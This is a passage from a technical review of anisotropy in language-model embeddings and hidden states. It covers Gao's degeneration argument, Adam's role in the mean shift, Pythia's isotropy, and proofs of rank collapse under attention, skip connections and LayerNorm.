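where C_k collects the other tokens' terms. Each of these falls as h_k · w falls. If there is a vector v with v · h_k < 0 for every k, which Gao and colleagues call a "uniformly negative direction", the loss keeps falling as w moves along v, and w grows without limit.

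A direction v that has a negative dot product with every hidden state h_k exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states doesn't contain the origin. If the hull does contain it, some weighted average Σα_k h_k equals 0. Taking the dot product with v gives Σα_k (v · h_k) = 0, which is impossible if every v · h_k is negative. If the hull doesn't contain the origin, some plane through the origin has the whole hull strictly on one side. The plane's normal pointing away from the hull then has a negative dot product with every hidden state.

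According to Gao and colleagues, the hull almost always misses the origin when a LayerNorm comes just before the unembedding matrix. Its output in coordinate c is y_c = g_c z_c + b_c, where the normalised numbers z_c sum to 0. Dividing by the gain and summing over coordinates gives

Σ_c y_c / g_c = Σ_c b_c / g_c

The right-hand side is the same for every token, so all final vectors lie in one hyperplane. The hyperplane passes through the origin only if Σ b_c / g_c is exactly 0, which training does not require.

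The condition is easy to meet, but the margin can be tiny. With 768 coordinates, a gain of 1 and random biases with a standard deviation of 0.1, the hyperplane typically passes about 0.1 from the origin, while the vectors are about 28 long. If the vectors are otherwise isotropic, this offset adds roughly 0.00001 to their average cosine, and the whole bias vector adds about 0.01. So a uniformly negative direction exists, but moving along it lowers the scores very slowly. The argument also doesn't cover Llama and the many other newer models that use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that neither subtracts the mean nor adds a bias.

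Most rare tokens do occur now and then. Gao and colleagues therefore split a rare token's loss into a part from the sentences without it, with weight 1 − ε, and a part from the sentences with it, with weight ε. They assume that the first part curves upwards by at least α in every direction, and that the second stays below B in absolute value and curves downwards by at most β. If ε < α/(α + β), the squared distance between the optimum of the first part and that of the whole loss is at most

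4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so the first parts of their losses have nearly the same optimum, and their vectors end up close together. This proof needs a penalty on long vectors. Without one, a uniformly negative direction puts the first part's optimum at infinity, and the required curvature α doesn't exist. The proof also keeps all other parameters fixed, but in real training the hidden states change too.

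BERT's vocabulary includes 994 placeholder tokens that never appeared in training as inputs or targets, so the output layer has only pushed their vectors away from hidden states. Their average cosine similarity is 0.27 with a group of very frequent tokens and 0.63 with a group of rare ones. We would expect the higher similarity with rare tokens if, for nearly all of training, the output layer pushes them the same way as the placeholders.

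As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine similarity between word vectors to the loss as a penalty. Since this average is essentially the squared length of the mean unit vector, the penalty acts only on the shared direction. English-to-German translation improved from 27.30 to 28.38 on the BLEU scale, which scores overlap with human translations. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that, even with the penalty, the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions.

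### A ball that has moved away from the origin

Gao and colleagues described the word vectors as a narrow cone after projecting them onto two dimensions. A ball of points shifted away from the origin looks much the same in such a projection. Subtracting the mean vector distinguishes the two because it removes the shift without changing the shape.

For most early models, the ball is the better description. Centring the embedding matrix raises the partition ratio I(W) from 0.12 to 0.91 in the smallest GPT-2 and from 0.39 to 0.98 in BERT-base-uncased. In RoBERTa-large, an encoder closely related to BERT, the ratio rises from 0.07 to only 0.64.

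"Nearly isotropic" is a generous reading of these figures, because short vectors raise I(W). BERT-base-uncased's word vectors have an average length of 1.40 and their mean vector has a length of 0.94, so their total variance after centring is about 1.1. If the projections are roughly normal, one direction could have about 30 times the average variance and I(W) could still be 0.98. The mean shift is the largest departure from isotropy in these matrices, but tokens of similar frequency remain clustered after centring removes it.

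### Adam turns the pushes into a shift

The common enemy effect doesn't explain the shift by itself, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show by adding up the gradients over the whole vocabulary:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − δᵢₜ) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

The pull on the target token's unembedding vector exactly cancels the sum of the pushes on all the others. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so it leaves the mean of the unembedding vectors at its initial value, with or without momentum.

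The cancellation occurs because softmax probabilities do not change when every score shifts by the same amount. Adding the same vector c to every eᵢ shifts every score by c · h, so it changes the mean of the eᵢ without changing the loss. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, one could therefore subtract the mean from every unembedding vector after training without changing any prediction.

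Cosines can still be high when the mean is fixed. If 1% of the vectors move 99 units in one direction and the other 99% move 1 unit in the opposite direction, the mean doesn't change, but nearly all pairs share a component. SGD could in principle produce this pattern, with the frequent tokens as the 1%.

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that gives every parameter its own effective learning rate. Adam keeps a running average m̂ of each parameter's gradient and another, v̂, of the squared gradient, and changes the parameter by

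−η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

where η is the overall learning rate and ε is now a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rare tokens usually have tiny gradients, so their v̂ is small and their steps are relatively large. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured v̂ during training and found it roughly proportional to token frequency, with an average R² of 0.85 for the linear fits. A token that is 10,000 times rarer therefore has an effective learning rate about 100 times as high.

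With unequal learning rates, the pushes and pulls no longer cancel. Suppose the model gives a frequent target token a probability of 0.5. The loss pulls the target toward h by 0.5h and pushes the other tokens away by a total of 0.5h. If 0.1h of that push falls on rare tokens with a learning rate 100 times as high, it has the effect of a 10h push, and the vocabulary as a whole moves away from h.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by changing the optimiser. For the embedding parameters only, their "Coupled Adam" replaces each token's v̂ with the average over the vocabulary, which restores the cancellation. They trained GPT-2-style models and larger Llama-style ones with tied embeddings. They also tried SGD for the embeddings in the smallest model. The relative mean in the table is the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors.

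| Model and training data | Optimiser for the embeddings | I(W) | Relative mean | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, 20B tokens | Adam | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| | SGD | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.83 | 0.03 | 2.97 |
| 2.6B parameters, 210B tokens | Adam | 0.34 | 0.41 | 2.131 |
| | Coupled Adam | 0.65 | 0.14 | 2.129 |

This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the architecture and the data stay the same. The smaller models also had three runs per setting. Coupled Adam also made the word vectors more useful. In the 125M model, the correlation between their cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.57. It is less certain that Coupled Adam improves the model itself. In the larger models, which had one run per setting, it gave a slightly higher loss with quarter-size datasets and a barely lower loss with the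 full datasets.

Some of the shift returns at scale even with Coupled Adam, with a relative mean of 0.14. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause. In a tied matrix, each vector also receives a gradient through its use as an input, and those gradients need not sum to zero. They did not train an untied model to test this.

I(W) can also be misleading in these experiments. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk raised the effective learning rate of the embeddings in Coupled Adam, I(W) fell to 0.01 although the relative mean was only 0.06. I(W) probably fell because the vectors were long, with an average length of about 22 in that run.

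Adam's role also makes it harder to tell why Gao's penalty helps. Gao and colleagues also tried the penalty on a recurrent language model trained with a form of SGD, and perplexity fell by up to 2.0 points. SGD should have caused little shift in that model, though tied inputs may have contributed some, so the penalty may help for reasons other than removing a shift.

### An exception at the output of Pythia

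Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, propose several well-trained isotropic models as counterexamples to the claim that cross-entropy training always leads to anisotropy. They studied Pythia, a family of open decoder models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and checkpoints saved throughout training. All the models were trained with cross-entropy and have a final LayerNorm.

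In the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, the unembedding matrix has an I(W) between 0.73 and 0.82. Machina and Mercer give 0.52 as the highest value in earlier work, although BERT-base-cased has 0.59. Centring brings I(W) close to 1 in the large Pythia models, so they too have a small shift. In the 6.9B model, the average cosine between final-layer representations is only 0.14.

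In the middle layers of the 1.4B and 6.9B models, however, the average cosine is high, especially in the larger model. It drops sharply in the last Transformer layer and the final LayerNorm. Holmström and colleagues found the same late drop in most of the newer models they measured. The title of Machina and Mercer's paper is therefore accurate for these models' outputs but overstated for the whole network.

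The training curves don't match a steady accumulation of pushes either. The 70M model's unembedding matrix lost much of its isotropy right after random initialization, then recovered. About a third of the way through training, it began a second decline that left it almost completely anisotropic. The 410M model's matrix had the same early dip and recovery but didn't collapse later. In the 6.9B model, the matrix's isotropy declined gradually and settled near 0.77.

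Machina and Mercer attribute the collapse to the hidden states sharing a direction. When the states point in many directions, pushes from different positions in a batch largely cancel, but once the states share a direction, the pushes reinforce each other and the anisotropy keeps growing. This account fits the gradient, but it doesn't explain what starts the growth in the 70M model or why it doesn't happen in the larger models.

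The final LayerNorm offers a clue. If the normalised vectors are otherwise isotropic, the average cosine of its outputs is about

‖b‖² / (‖b‖² + ‖g‖²)

so a small bias relative to the gain keeps the shared direction weak. A bias 0.4 times as long as the gain would be enough to produce the 0.14 of the 6.9B model. Machina and Mercer found the smallest biases, both in absolute terms and relative to the gain, in the isotropic Pythia models. In these models the gain grew during training while the bias stayed small. In the 70M model, both grew as isotropy fell. They describe this as large models optimising their LayerNorm for isotropy, but they also make no claim about which change causes the other. The bias could grow because the model is storing word frequencies in it, for instance, and the anisotropy would then be a side effect.

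### Weight tying and the missing ablation

Machina and Mercer consider Pythia's separate embedding and unembedding matrices its most distinctive architectural feature. Tying, which uses one matrix for both roles, might matter because a shift that Adam creates at the output also enters at the input. Every token's vector then starts with the same component, which the skip connections can carry to later layers. In an untied model, the two matrices can develop separately, and Pythia's embedding matrices are indeed nearly isotropic.

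But untying is not enough. The 70M and 160M Pythia models are untied too, and they have the worst isotropy in the comparison. GPT-NeoX-20B, another untied EleutherAI model, closely resembles Pythia in architecture, data and training. Its isotropy is the next best after the large Pythia models but clearly worse, which Machina and Mercer find surprising. They also mention an LLM360 model with untied matrices and poor isotropy, although it doesn't use LayerNorm as its final operation.

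Training the same model on the same data with and without weight tying would largely settle whether tying contributes to anisotropy. Machina and Mercer call for this ablation but didn't run it. Until someone does, weight tying remains a plausible contributor that fits a handful of models but not several others.

The Adam explanation doesn't resolve the puzzle either. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk cite Pythia's isotropy as agreeing with their analysis. But their derivation leaves out the gradient that a tied matrix receives through its inputs, so it describes untied models most accurately. It predicts a shift in Pythia's unembedding matrix, which Adam also trained, but not the size of the shift. That depends on how much the hidden states have in common during training, which the optimiser alone doesn't determine.

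### Frequent tokens and flat directions

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, an ICML paper, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) try to explain why training favours a few directions inside the network. Their account also relies on word frequency, but it concerns frequent tokens instead of rare ones.

Bernas and colleagues start by observing that the vectors of frequent tokens vary less. For each token, they took the embedding vectors at successive checkpoints after the warm-up phase and measured their average distance from their centre. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of open decoders, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. In two sizes of the encoder EuroBERT, the correlations were only −0.2 and 0.1. The Adam optimizer provides a simpler explanation for the pattern in decoders, since it gives rare tokens larger steps relative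 to their gradients. Bernas and colleagues make a strong assumption when they treat the movement between checkpoints as a sample of the positions a token's representation can take.

Suppose the representations near some centre μ lie on a smooth curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space. A representation's displacement from μ has a tangent part v, which lies in the flat plane touching the surface at μ, and a normal part n, which is perpendicular to that plane. If v has length r, n has a length of order r². On a circle of radius 1, a point 0.1 along the tangent is about 0.005 away from the circle. Frequent tokens stay close to their centres, so their normal part is very small.

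The gradient of a weight matrix W that multiplies this displacement is the average of δ(v + n)ᵀ, where δ is the gradient from the layers above. The tangent part, which comes from v, is at most of order r, and the normal part, which comes from n, is at most of order r². For small r, training therefore changes W mainly along the tangent directions. Once W responds more strongly to those directions, later gradients depend on them even more. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this preference may reinforce itself.

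Attention and skip connections could amplify the tangent part of a representation. An attention score is a product of two representations, so its tangent part is of order r², while the terms that involve n are of order r³ or smaller. The softmax then exponentiates the differences between scores. Skip connections copy both parts of the representation forward unchanged, but each block adds output mostly along the tangent directions, so the tangent part grows from layer to layer.

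Because μ is subtracted first, this theory explains little about the mean shift. It could explain why the cloud of representations is stretched, but not why unrelated tokens have a high average cosine similarity.

Bernas and colleagues tested the theory on ten models, including EuroBERT, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo-1B. For a given layer and a chosen "anchor" token, they pooled representations from the first 30% of training and used their top principal components to approximate the tangent directions. They measured how much of the gradient lay along these directions, both early in training and in the last 30%, and compared this with the amount along orthogonal directions.

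Early in training, the tangent directions typically had at least ten times as much gradient energy per dimension as the normal directions. Removing them also made the gradient more isotropic, as measured by a version of IsoScore. In the middle of EuroBERT-610M, the score rose by 24%, while removing an equal number of normal directions lowered it by 0.2%. The effect usually weakened later in training. At EuroBERT-610M's last layer, the energy ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6. Exceptions included the French encoder ModernCamemBERT, where the ratio in the middle layer rose from 66 to 337.

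These results are weaker evidence for the theory than they appear, because the test would tend to give a high energy ratio even if the theory were false. The gradient matrix is a sum of products δⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ, so it contains the displacements xⱼ − μ. Even if the δⱼ were random and independent of the representations, the expected energy along a direction would be proportional to the representations' variance in that direction. The top principal components have the most variance, so any representations whose variance is concentrated in a few directions would be expected to give a high ratio, whether or not they lie on a curved surface. Repeating the test with randomised δⱼ would show how much of the ratio comes from variance alone.

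The energy test is also statistically limited. It used only 20 random comparison subspaces, so its p-value can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, however strong the effect. That minimum is barely under the usual 0.05 threshold for a single test, and the study reports dozens of tests. A separate sign test, which checks whether removing the tangent directions improves isotropy more than the comparison does for most anchor tokens, often gives p-values as low as 6 × 10⁻⁸.

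Even if the mechanism is right, Bernas and colleagues claim it only for small displacements and mainly for early training. They argue that the geometry formed early persists because later updates are smaller, but acknowledge that the theory doesn't fully explain how the loss reshapes the representations afterwards. They measured the anisotropy of gradients rather than of representations, and the two need not match.

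### Why the middle layers need another explanation

The training loss and word frequencies explain the shift in the embedding and unembedding matrices well. The strongest evidence is that changing the optimiser nearly removes this shift in small models. They explain the anisotropy of the hidden layers much less well. A shift of the unembedding matrix can't push the hidden states in its own direction, because a vector common to all eᵢ cancels in the gradient Σpᵢeᵢ − e_t. In tied models, the shift can still reach the hidden states through the input embeddings. The Pythia models are untied, which largely prevents this, but the average cosine in the middle of the 6.9B model is still high.

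The need to store word frequencies could also create a shared direction in earlier layers, since skip connections pass gradients from the output back through all the layers. But a baseline for the token scores only affects them if it is present at the output, and Pythia-6.9B removes most of its shared direction just before that point. Godey and colleagues also report anisotropy in character-level models, where rare vocabulary items should matter much less. Word frequency may still affect particular coordinates, as work on outlier dimensions suggests, without creating the direction that all tokens share. In Pythia-6.9B, the embeddings are nearly isotropic and the final representations have an average cosine of only 0.14, so most of the shared direction must arise in the layers between them.

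## Attention as averaging: why token vectors move towards each other

Attention averages the vectors of different tokens. These averages usually differ from each other less than the original vectors do, so we would expect tokens to become more alike with every attention layer. Researchers have proved this under certain conditions for networks made only of attention layers. Transformers also have skip connections, MLPs and LayerNorm, which change the outcome, and in trained models averaging explains only part of the anisotropy.

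### Why averages lie closer together

A head's output rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ is a weighted average of the value vectors, so it lies in their convex hull. For any direction u, the dot product rᵢ · u is a weighted average of the dot products vⱼ · u, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The outputs therefore spread no further in any direction than the value vectors do.

This limits the spread but doesn't shrink it. If each token put all its weight on itself, the outputs would simply be the value vectors. The spread shrinks when tokens give weight to the same places. Write o for the weight that tokens i and k have in common:

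o = Σⱼ min(aᵢⱼ, aₖⱼ)

This common weight cancels when we subtract one output from the other. The rest of each token's weight adds up to 1 − o, so

|(rᵢ − rₖ) · u| ≤ (1 − o) R

If every token gives each of the n tokens a weight of at least ε, then o is at least nε, and one round of averaging multiplies the spread by at most 1 − nε. Over many rounds, the spread shrinks exponentially.

### Three tokens, with and without a skip connection

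Suppose that three tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and that each token gives a weight of 0.5 to itself and 0.25 to each of the others. There is one head, the value matrix is the identity, and there is no LayerNorm. Write x̄ for the mean of the three vectors and dᵢ = xᵢ − x̄ for a token's deviation from it. Deviations sum to zero, so those of the other two tokens add up to −dᵢ, and the head's output for token i is

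x̄ + 0.5dᵢ − 0.25dᵢ = x̄ + 0.25dᵢ

The mean stays the same and every deviation shrinks to a quarter. A skip connection adds the old vector x̄ + dᵢ, which gives

2x̄ + 1.25dᵢ

Now the deviations grow, but the mean grows faster. Relative to the mean, the deviations still shrink by a factor of 1.25/2 = 0.625 in each layer.

| Layers | Relative deviation, attention only | Cosine, attention only | Relative deviation, with skip | Cosine, with skip |
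|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.988 | 0.391 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.999 | 0.244 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.095 | 0.97 |

After five layers with the skip connection, the differences between the token vectors are three times as large as at the start, but the mean is 32 times as long, so the cosines between them are 0.97. Subtracting the mean recovers the original differences exactly, apart from their scale. Tokens can therefore point in nearly the same direction without losing information.

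Averaging makes token vectors point in more similar directions only if their mean is non-zero. If three vectors of equal length lie in a plane at 120° to each other, their mean is zero, and averaging changes their lengths but not the cosines between them. Exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Even the mean of 1,000 perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 3% as long as each of them, and repeated averaging increases the mean's share of each vector.

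The mean can also differ from text to text. In the earlier model m + s + e, with squared lengths of 400, 300 and 300, complete averaging within each text removes e, the part specific to the token. The average cosine within a text then rises from 0.7 to 1. Between texts, which share only m, it rises from 0.4 to 400/700, or about 0.57. If m were zero, the average cosine between texts would stay at 0, because averaging within each text can't create a direction that all texts share.

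### The cubic rate of pure attention

In the three-token example, the weights are the same in every layer. In real attention they depend on the tokens, and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that this dependence can make tokens converge much faster. They stack the n token vectors as the rows of a matrix X and define the residual res(X) as what remains after subtracting the closest matrix with identical rows. If distance is measured in the usual Euclidean norm, the rows of the residual are the deviations dᵢ. When the residual is zero, all tokens have the same vector and X has rank at most one, which is why researchers call the convergence "rank collapse".

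The proof uses the fact that a softmax doesn't change when one adds the same number to all its inputs. Let B be W_QᵀW_K/√d_k, so that the attention score is sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀBxⱼ. Substituting x̄ + dᵢ and x̄ + dⱼ gives four terms:

sᵢⱼ = x̄ᵀBx̄ + dᵢᵀBx̄ + x̄ᵀBdⱼ + dᵢᵀBdⱼ

The terms x̄ᵀBx̄ and dᵢᵀBx̄ are the same for every j, so they have no effect on token i's weights. The term x̄ᵀBdⱼ affects the weights in the same way for every token i. Only dᵢᵀBdⱼ makes the weights differ from one token i to another, and it has size r² if the deviations have size r.

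When the deviations are small, all tokens therefore use almost the same weights qⱼ, with differences of order r². The output for token i is

x̄ + Σⱼ qⱼdⱼ + Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − qⱼ)dⱼ

Only the last sum depends on i. Its terms multiply differences of order r² by deviations of order r, so the new deviations are of order r³. As tokens become more alike, their attention weights do too, which makes the tokens even more alike.

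For a single head in each of L layers, the theorem bounds the final residual by

‖res(output)‖ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · ‖res(X)‖^(3^L), with c = 4β/√d_k

where β is an upper limit, in every layer, on the norm of W_QᵀW_K times the norm of W_V. The exponent 3^L itself grows exponentially with depth, so Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential.

They give 4β < √d_k as the condition for convergence when the input has a small residual. The residual must be small because one layer turns a bound of r into cr³, which is smaller than r only if cr² < 1. With c = 0.5 and r = 1, the bound falls to 0.5, then 0.06, then 0.0001. With the same c and r = 2, it rises to 4 and then 32, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

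Inputs of realistic size are far outside the guaranteed range. The theorem's norm for a matrix is the geometric mean of its largest row sum and largest column sum, using absolute values of the entries. For 128 tokens with 768 coordinates and typical deviations of 1 per coordinate, the residual has a norm of roughly 250, so c would have to be below about 0.00002 for the guarantee to hold. Random weights with variance 1/768 and 64-dimensional heads give a c of around 20. The theorem therefore describes how collapse proceeds once tokens are very similar, and experiments are needed to show whether ordinary inputs reach that point.

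Dong and colleagues ran 32 excerpts of Wikipedia biographies, each 128 tokens long, through BERT, XLNet and ALBERT, a relative of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. When they removed the skip connections, the residual quickly fell towards zero relative to the size of the representations, even if they kept the MLPs. This happened both before and after training. They caution that a trained MLP without skip connections receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the test probably understates what MLPs do.

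The theorem applies only to networks without skip connections or MLPs. Ordinary language models have both, so it doesn't show that token vectors in GPT-2 or Llama must converge.

### Many heads and many paths

With H heads in each of L layers, the output of such a network is a sum over H^L paths, where each path chooses one head per layer. A path contributes P_path X W_path, where P_path is the product of the chosen heads' attention matrices and W_path is the product of their value and output matrices. Each attention matrix has non-negative rows that sum to one, and so does any product of these matrices, so every path averages the token vectors. Dong and colleagues show that the residual still collapses doubly exponentially with several heads if 4βH < √d_k and the input's residual is small enough.

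A skip connection lets a path bypass a layer. In a network with L layers of H heads, (L choose l) × H^l paths then go through exactly l heads. The single path with l = 0 carries the input to the end unchanged. Dong and colleagues suggest that the short paths prevent collapse and that a Transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks. But short paths are rare enough that they could dominate only if the long ones contribute very little. With 12 layers of 12 heads, only 144 of some 23 trillion paths go through a single head.

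To test this, Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer models to memorise random labels, sort letters and find the convex hull of ten points. They then computed predictions using only randomly chosen paths of the same length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing. But the paths were trained together, so a long path may still help by correcting the others even if it predicts nothing alone.

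The theorem also supports this account only indirectly, because the cubic rate requires each layer to compute its attention weights from tokens that have already become similar. In a network with skip connections, even a head at the end of a long path computes its weights from the full residual stream, where the tokens may still be quite different. Long paths still average tokens repeatedly, but the argument for the cubic rate does not cover them.

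Dong and colleagues prove that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the residual at least as large as it was at the input, however deep the network. Their example sets every value matrix to zero, which switches attention off. Collapse therefore isn't inevitable, but cosines can approach 1 without it. In the three-token example with a skip connection, the cosines approach 1 even though the deviations grow by a factor of 1.25 in each layer.

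For MLPs, they prove only an upper bound, which multiplies c by λ, a limit on how much the MLP can stretch the distance between two inputs. A larger λ weakens the guarantee of collapse but doesn't prove that collapse slows down. They saw a slowdown in a toy model, a single layer applied repeatedly to trace two arcs of a circle. Without skip connections or an MLP, the two traces merged into one point at small widths. Adding either one stopped or greatly slowed the merging.

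### Skip connections in an untrained network

The three-token example exaggerates the growth of the mean, because with an identity value matrix each layer adds the mean to itself. A random value matrix turns the mean in a new direction, almost perpendicular to the old one, so the squared lengths of the two vectors add. With the same attention weights, each layer then multiplies the squared length of the mean by 2 and that of the deviations by 1.0625. Relative to the mean, the deviations shrink to 0.73 times their previous size in each layer, rather than 0.625 times.

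Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, worked out this growth for a whole untrained Transformer with skip connections. They assume that attention is uniform, with a weight of 1/n on every token, and they replace the MLP's nonlinear function by a linear one. Attention then adds the same vector to every token. The deviations don't change, and the squared length of the mean doubles. If the n input tokens are perpendicular and equally long, their formulas give an expected correlation (roughly, the average cosine) after L layers of

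ρ = (2^L − 1) / (2^L − 1 + n)

For 128 tokens, this is 0.50 after 7 layers and 0.97 after 12. It tends to 1 as depth grows, so skip connections alone don't keep the token vectors of an untrained network apart.

One remedy is to multiply each block's output by a factor α before adding it to the stream. This changes the 2 in the formula to 1 + α². If α is 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, then (1 + 1/L)^L never exceeds e, about 2.72, and the correlation of the 128 tokens stays near 0.013 at any depth. Each layer still averages, but all L layers together average the tokens no more than one or two unscaled layers would.

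Noci and colleagues also found that LayerNorm hardly affects the correlations when this scaling is used. Without the scaling, correlations rose more slowly if LayerNorm came before each block, as in most current models. A likely reason is that the stream keeps growing while the blocks receive inputs of constant size, so each new contribution is smaller relative to the stream. This would have much the same effect as reducing α with depth.

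High correlation at initialisation makes a network hard to train. If all tokens have the same vector, any attention weights produce the same average, so changing W_Q or W_K has no effect on the output and their gradients are exactly zero. For n tokens that all have a correlation of ρ with each other, Noci and colleagues show that the squared gradient of the attention output is proportional to (1 − ρ)² for the query matrix and to 1 + ρ(n − 1) for the value matrix. Compared with uncorrelated tokens, a correlation of 0.9 among 128 tokens cuts the squared query gradient to 1% and makes the squared value gradient 115 times as large.

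They suggest this mismatch is one reason why Transformers usually need Adam instead of SGD. On a German-to-English translation task, a model with six encoder and six decoder layers reached a BLEU score of 31.36 with SGD and 35.39 with Adam. SGD reached 32.79 when they replaced LayerNorm with the depth-dependent scaling, and 35.69 when they also multiplied the attention scores by a constant to enlarge the query and key gradients. Most of the improvement came from that constant, so preventing alignment explains only part of it.

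### Attention masks and the first token

Dong's proof assumes that every token can attend to every other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, extend the result to masked attention without skip connections, MLPs or LayerNorm. Their theorem covers any mask with a "center" token that influences every other token, either directly or through intermediate tokens over several layers. If this takes at most r steps, and every permitted attention weight is at least ε, the deviations after t layers are at most

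C (1 − ε^r)^(t/r)

for some constant C. The theorem also assumes that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as layers accumulate.

With a causal mask and identity value matrices, the first token's vector never changes, because that token can attend only to itself. All later tokens can attend to it, so their vectors converge to its vector instead of to the mean. If the second token divides its attention equally between the first token and itself, the distance between their vectors halves in every layer.

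Local masks slow this down. If a token can attend only to itself and the token before it, the first token needs 127 layers to influence the 128th, so a 12-layer model could not bring them all together. Wu and colleagues confirmed the slowdown on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, using versions of BERT reduced to attention alone. The deviations shrank exponentially under all four masks they tried, but more slowly under the more local ones. Sharper attention makes ε smaller, so tokens have less weight in common. It also slowed the collapse, especially in early layers and when every token could attend to every other.

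### LayerNorm and collapse

Dong and colleagues claimed that LayerNorm plays no role in rank collapse. They wrote it as a matrix that multiplies X from the right. Merging this matrix with the value matrix leaves an attention network of the same form. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a mistake, because a matrix on the right treats all tokens alike, but LayerNorm scales each token by its own factor and so has to multiply from the left. Their own analysis uses a simplified LayerNorm that only rescales each token to length 1.

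Rescaling tokens can't change the rank of X in a single layer either, so any benefit has to build up over many layers. Whether it does depends on the value matrices. If these are orthogonal, meaning they only rotate or reflect vectors, the tokens still converge exponentially under broad conditions. This is easy to see when no two tokens start more than 90° apart. The dot product of two averages is then at least as large as the smallest cosine among the tokens, and it is larger if both averages give weight to the same token. An average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so rescaling it to length 1 can't reduce a positive dot product. The smallest cosine therefore rises towards 1.

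Other value matrices can keep tokens apart. Wu and colleagues construct an example with two tokens in two dimensions under a causal mask, where the second token gives half its weight to each. In one version, the value matrix adds twice the first coordinate to the second, so (a, b) becomes (a, b + 2a). The first token settles at (0, 1), and the second, from suitable starting points, at (−0.5, −0.87). One can check that it stays there:

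- Averaging it with the first token gives (−0.25, 0.07).
- The value matrix turns this into (−0.25, −0.43).
- LayerNorm restores the length to 1, which gives (−0.5, −0.87) again.

The value matrix cancels the first token's pull on the second, but it also halves the length of the second token's vector. Without LayerNorm, the next layer would apply a full-sized pull to this shortened vector, the value matrix would no longer cancel that pull, and the two tokens' vectors would merge.

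More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that a network of attention and LayerNorm, with suitable weights and a causal mask, can have equilibria of every possible rank, and that a non-negligible set of inputs never collapses to rank one. This refutes the claim that LayerNorm has no effect on collapse. It doesn't show that LayerNorm usually prevents collapse, because the result requires suitable value matrices, and relatively few starting points in their simulations led to the high-rank equilibria.

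They add that these equilibria are anisotropic, with the tokens in a narrow region. In the two-token example, however, the vectors are about 150° apart, so they lie close to a single line but point in nearly opposite directions along it. They therefore lack the shared direction that a high average cosine indicates.

Wu and colleagues found that token vectors' deviations from their mean stayed well above zero in an untrained BERT reduced to attention and LayerNorm. This seems to contradict the finding of Noci and colleagues that tokens in untrained networks become almost parallel. The results may differ partly because Wu and colleagues report the total size of the deviations, not their size relative to the mean. LayerNorm fixes the length of each 768-coordinate vector at about 28, so for 128 tokens the total is about 310 if the average cosine is 0, and still about 31 if it is 0.99.

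### Sharp attention at initialisation

Starting training with larger query and key weights makes attention sharper, which might prevent the token collapse that uniform attention causes. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated the effect of larger weights in the limit of very wide networks and very long sequences. They set the standard deviation of the attention scores to β√(log T), where T is the number of tokens and β here controls the scale of the weights. The attention formula then has the same form as the random energy model, a system that physicists had already solved.

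For tokens of normalised length with an average cosine of ρ, they find a sharp transition at

β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ))

Below β_c, no token keeps a noticeable share of the weight as the sequence grows. Every output approaches the mean, and a single layer without a skip connection brings all cosines to 1. Above β_c, a few tokens receive most of the weight. If Y is the sum of a row's squared attention weights, then Y tends to 1 − β_c/β, and the average cosine after the layer is

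ρ′ = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Y)

The formula divides the dot product of two outputs by their squared length. The dot product stays at ρ if the tokens attend to different places, while the squared length falls from 1 to Y + ρ(1 − Y) because averaging cancels part of the differences between vectors. With ρ = 0.1 and β at about twice its critical value, one layer raises the average cosine to 0.19. Token vectors therefore still move towards each other when attention is sharp, but much more slowly.

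Standard initialisation gives attention scores a standard deviation of about 1, well below the transition, which is at about 3.7 for 1,024 uncorrelated tokens. Above the transition there is a different problem, which Giorlandino and Goldt call "entropy collapse". Each token's attention is concentrated on a few tokens determined by the random weights, and training becomes unstable.

They conclude that weights should be small and skip connections strong. The critical β doesn't depend on the number of layers, but the minimum strength of the skip connections does. Multiplying the skip path by √L has the same effect on directions as dividing each block's output by √L, so this agrees with Noci's scaling. In a 60-layer BERT, the theory closely predicted how the average cosine rose from layer to layer. They also trained the model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, from two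 starting points in each regime. The models that began in either form of collapse failed to learn.

Giorlandino and Goldt report that an earlier theory by Cowsik and colleagues (2024) averaged the softmax's numerator and denominator separately, an approximation that fails when the query and key weights are large and therefore misses entropy collapse. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) models other features that theorists had neglected, including dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) and correlations between the input tokens.

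### Trained models collapse only in part

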